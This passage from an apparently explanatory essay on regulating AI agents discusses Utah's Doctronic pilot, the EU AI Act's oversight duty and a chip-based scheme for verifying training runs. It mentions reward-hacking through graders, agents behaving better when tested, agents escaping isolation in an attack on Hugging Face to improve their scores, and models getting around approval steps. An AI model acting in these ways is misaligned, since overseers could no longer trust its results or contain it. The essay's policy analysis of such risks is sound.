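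The state later tightened one condition. Doctronic could originally seek lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 in each group of medicines. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September 2026, according to company data cited by Nonalgorithmic. Because those are split among several groups, the change will probably keep physicians involved for much longer.

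The check on the company's figures is weaker than the limit itself. Doctronic reports 97 percent agreement with physicians and no adverse events, but according to Nonalgorithmic, Utah had only begun to review the company's results by November, using ten volunteer clinicians. Commercial pressure could also return through other states, because Doctronic plans to expand beyond Utah and a state that wants to attract such companies could offer them a shorter period of review.

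### Europe's duty of human oversight

The best-known general duty to keep AI systems under human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to disregard the system's output and stop it. The article also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A permission prompt that users approve without reading would arguably fall short of this standard.

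The duty doesn't apply yet because the EU has delayed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some types and 2 August 2028 for others (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, about five weeks before the first of these obligations were due to apply. A legal limit is harder to remove than a setting, but legislators can still postpone it before it takes effect.

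Many agents will fall outside the duty even then. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a certain kind of regulated product or helps to keep one safe, or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices, lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. Running a small shop isn't obviously in any of the eight areas, and neither is writing ordinary software.

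Gardhouse and colleagues also think the Act's approach to oversight poorly suits systems meant to work largely without people. The Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale and that its risks stay fairly stable, but an agent's tools and tasks may change from one day to the next. Separate rules cover the developers of general-purpose models, who must assess and reduce systemic risks if their models are powerful enough. Those rules come closer to regulating training, but they don't specify which results developers may reward.

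### Checking a rule about training

A law that limited training would need inspectors who could tell whether developers obeyed it. The best-known proposal for checking this is Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Under it, AI chips would occasionally save a copy of whatever model weights were in their memory. The developer would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would use those records to check that the run produced the saved weights. Governments would also track chip sales, so that nobody could train a large model on hidden hardware.

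Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a company has 100,000 chips and uses 5,000 of them for a forbidden run, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 5,000. If the run needs only 1,000 chips, inspectors need a sample of about 300 for the same chance. Large runs are therefore easier to find, so sampling suits a cap on computing power, like those in some of the pacing proposals, better than a rule about rewards. A developer can train a finished model on outcomes with much less computing power than it took to build the model.

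After finding a training run, an inspector enforcing a ban on rewarding outcomes would also have to read the scoring program and establish what it rewards. Some cases would be disputed. For example, a grader might give a coding agent a point for each sensible step but count a step as sensible only when the final tests pass, which rewards outcomes indirectly. The loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues showed that this kind of grading can bring hidden cheating back.

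A developer could also get around the rule by distilling a rival's outcome-trained model, because the developer's own records would show no outcome rewards. Inspectors would have to trace the training text to its source, possibly a company in another country.

Developers would also be reluctant to show outsiders their scoring programs, which are valuable trade secrets. Shavit's design tries to keep such details confidential, while Amodei's proposed law would place evaluators inside the companies. An evaluator with an employee's access could at least ask why a scoring program changed. For now, outsiders must mostly trust the developer to keep a promise about training and its staff to report a breach.

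### Four views of what to restrict

Mitchell, Ghosh and two co-authors argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people increase as people give agents more control. They want developers not to build agents that can write and run their own code without constraints set by people. This limit is simple to state, but coding agents are now so close to it that keeping it would mean restricting products people use every day. Under the condition above, a company would be unlikely to do that unless its rivals had to do the same.

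Another view, which Utah has adopted, is that agents should earn autonomy by proving reliable. The state's AI office writes that pilots leave the supervised stage "on evidence, not on schedule". This approach makes restraint easier to sustain, because a company that accepts strict review can expect to operate more cheaply later. But reliability on 100 acne cases is weak evidence about rare failures, and an agent that can tell when people are testing it may behave better during the trial than afterwards.

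There is good evidence for coding agents that requiring approval of every action adds friction without necessarily adding safety, as Anthropic argues. Utah's experience suggests that this isn't true of every kind of approval. In 13 of the Doctronic renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns, according to Nonalgorithmic. The AI completed nearly 600 renewals, so that is at least about one in 45 of those reviewed. The physicians may have been wrong in some cases, but they were clearly reading what they reviewed. They were professionals deciding whether a patient should get a drug, rather than users facing a stream of routine prompts.

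Others hold that only limits on training address the source of the risk. Bengio and colleagues, who proposed Scientist AI, think the danger comes from training systems to pursue goals. On this view, an approval step restrains a model that has already been trained to pursue a goal, and a capable enough model will find a way around it. The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence for this concern, since isolation failed to contain agents that were trying to get a better score. A limit on use may therefore be cheap enough for companies to keep under competition but still too weak to prevent the harm.

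The difficulty for this last group is that their preferred limit gives rivals the most to gain and inspectors the least to see.
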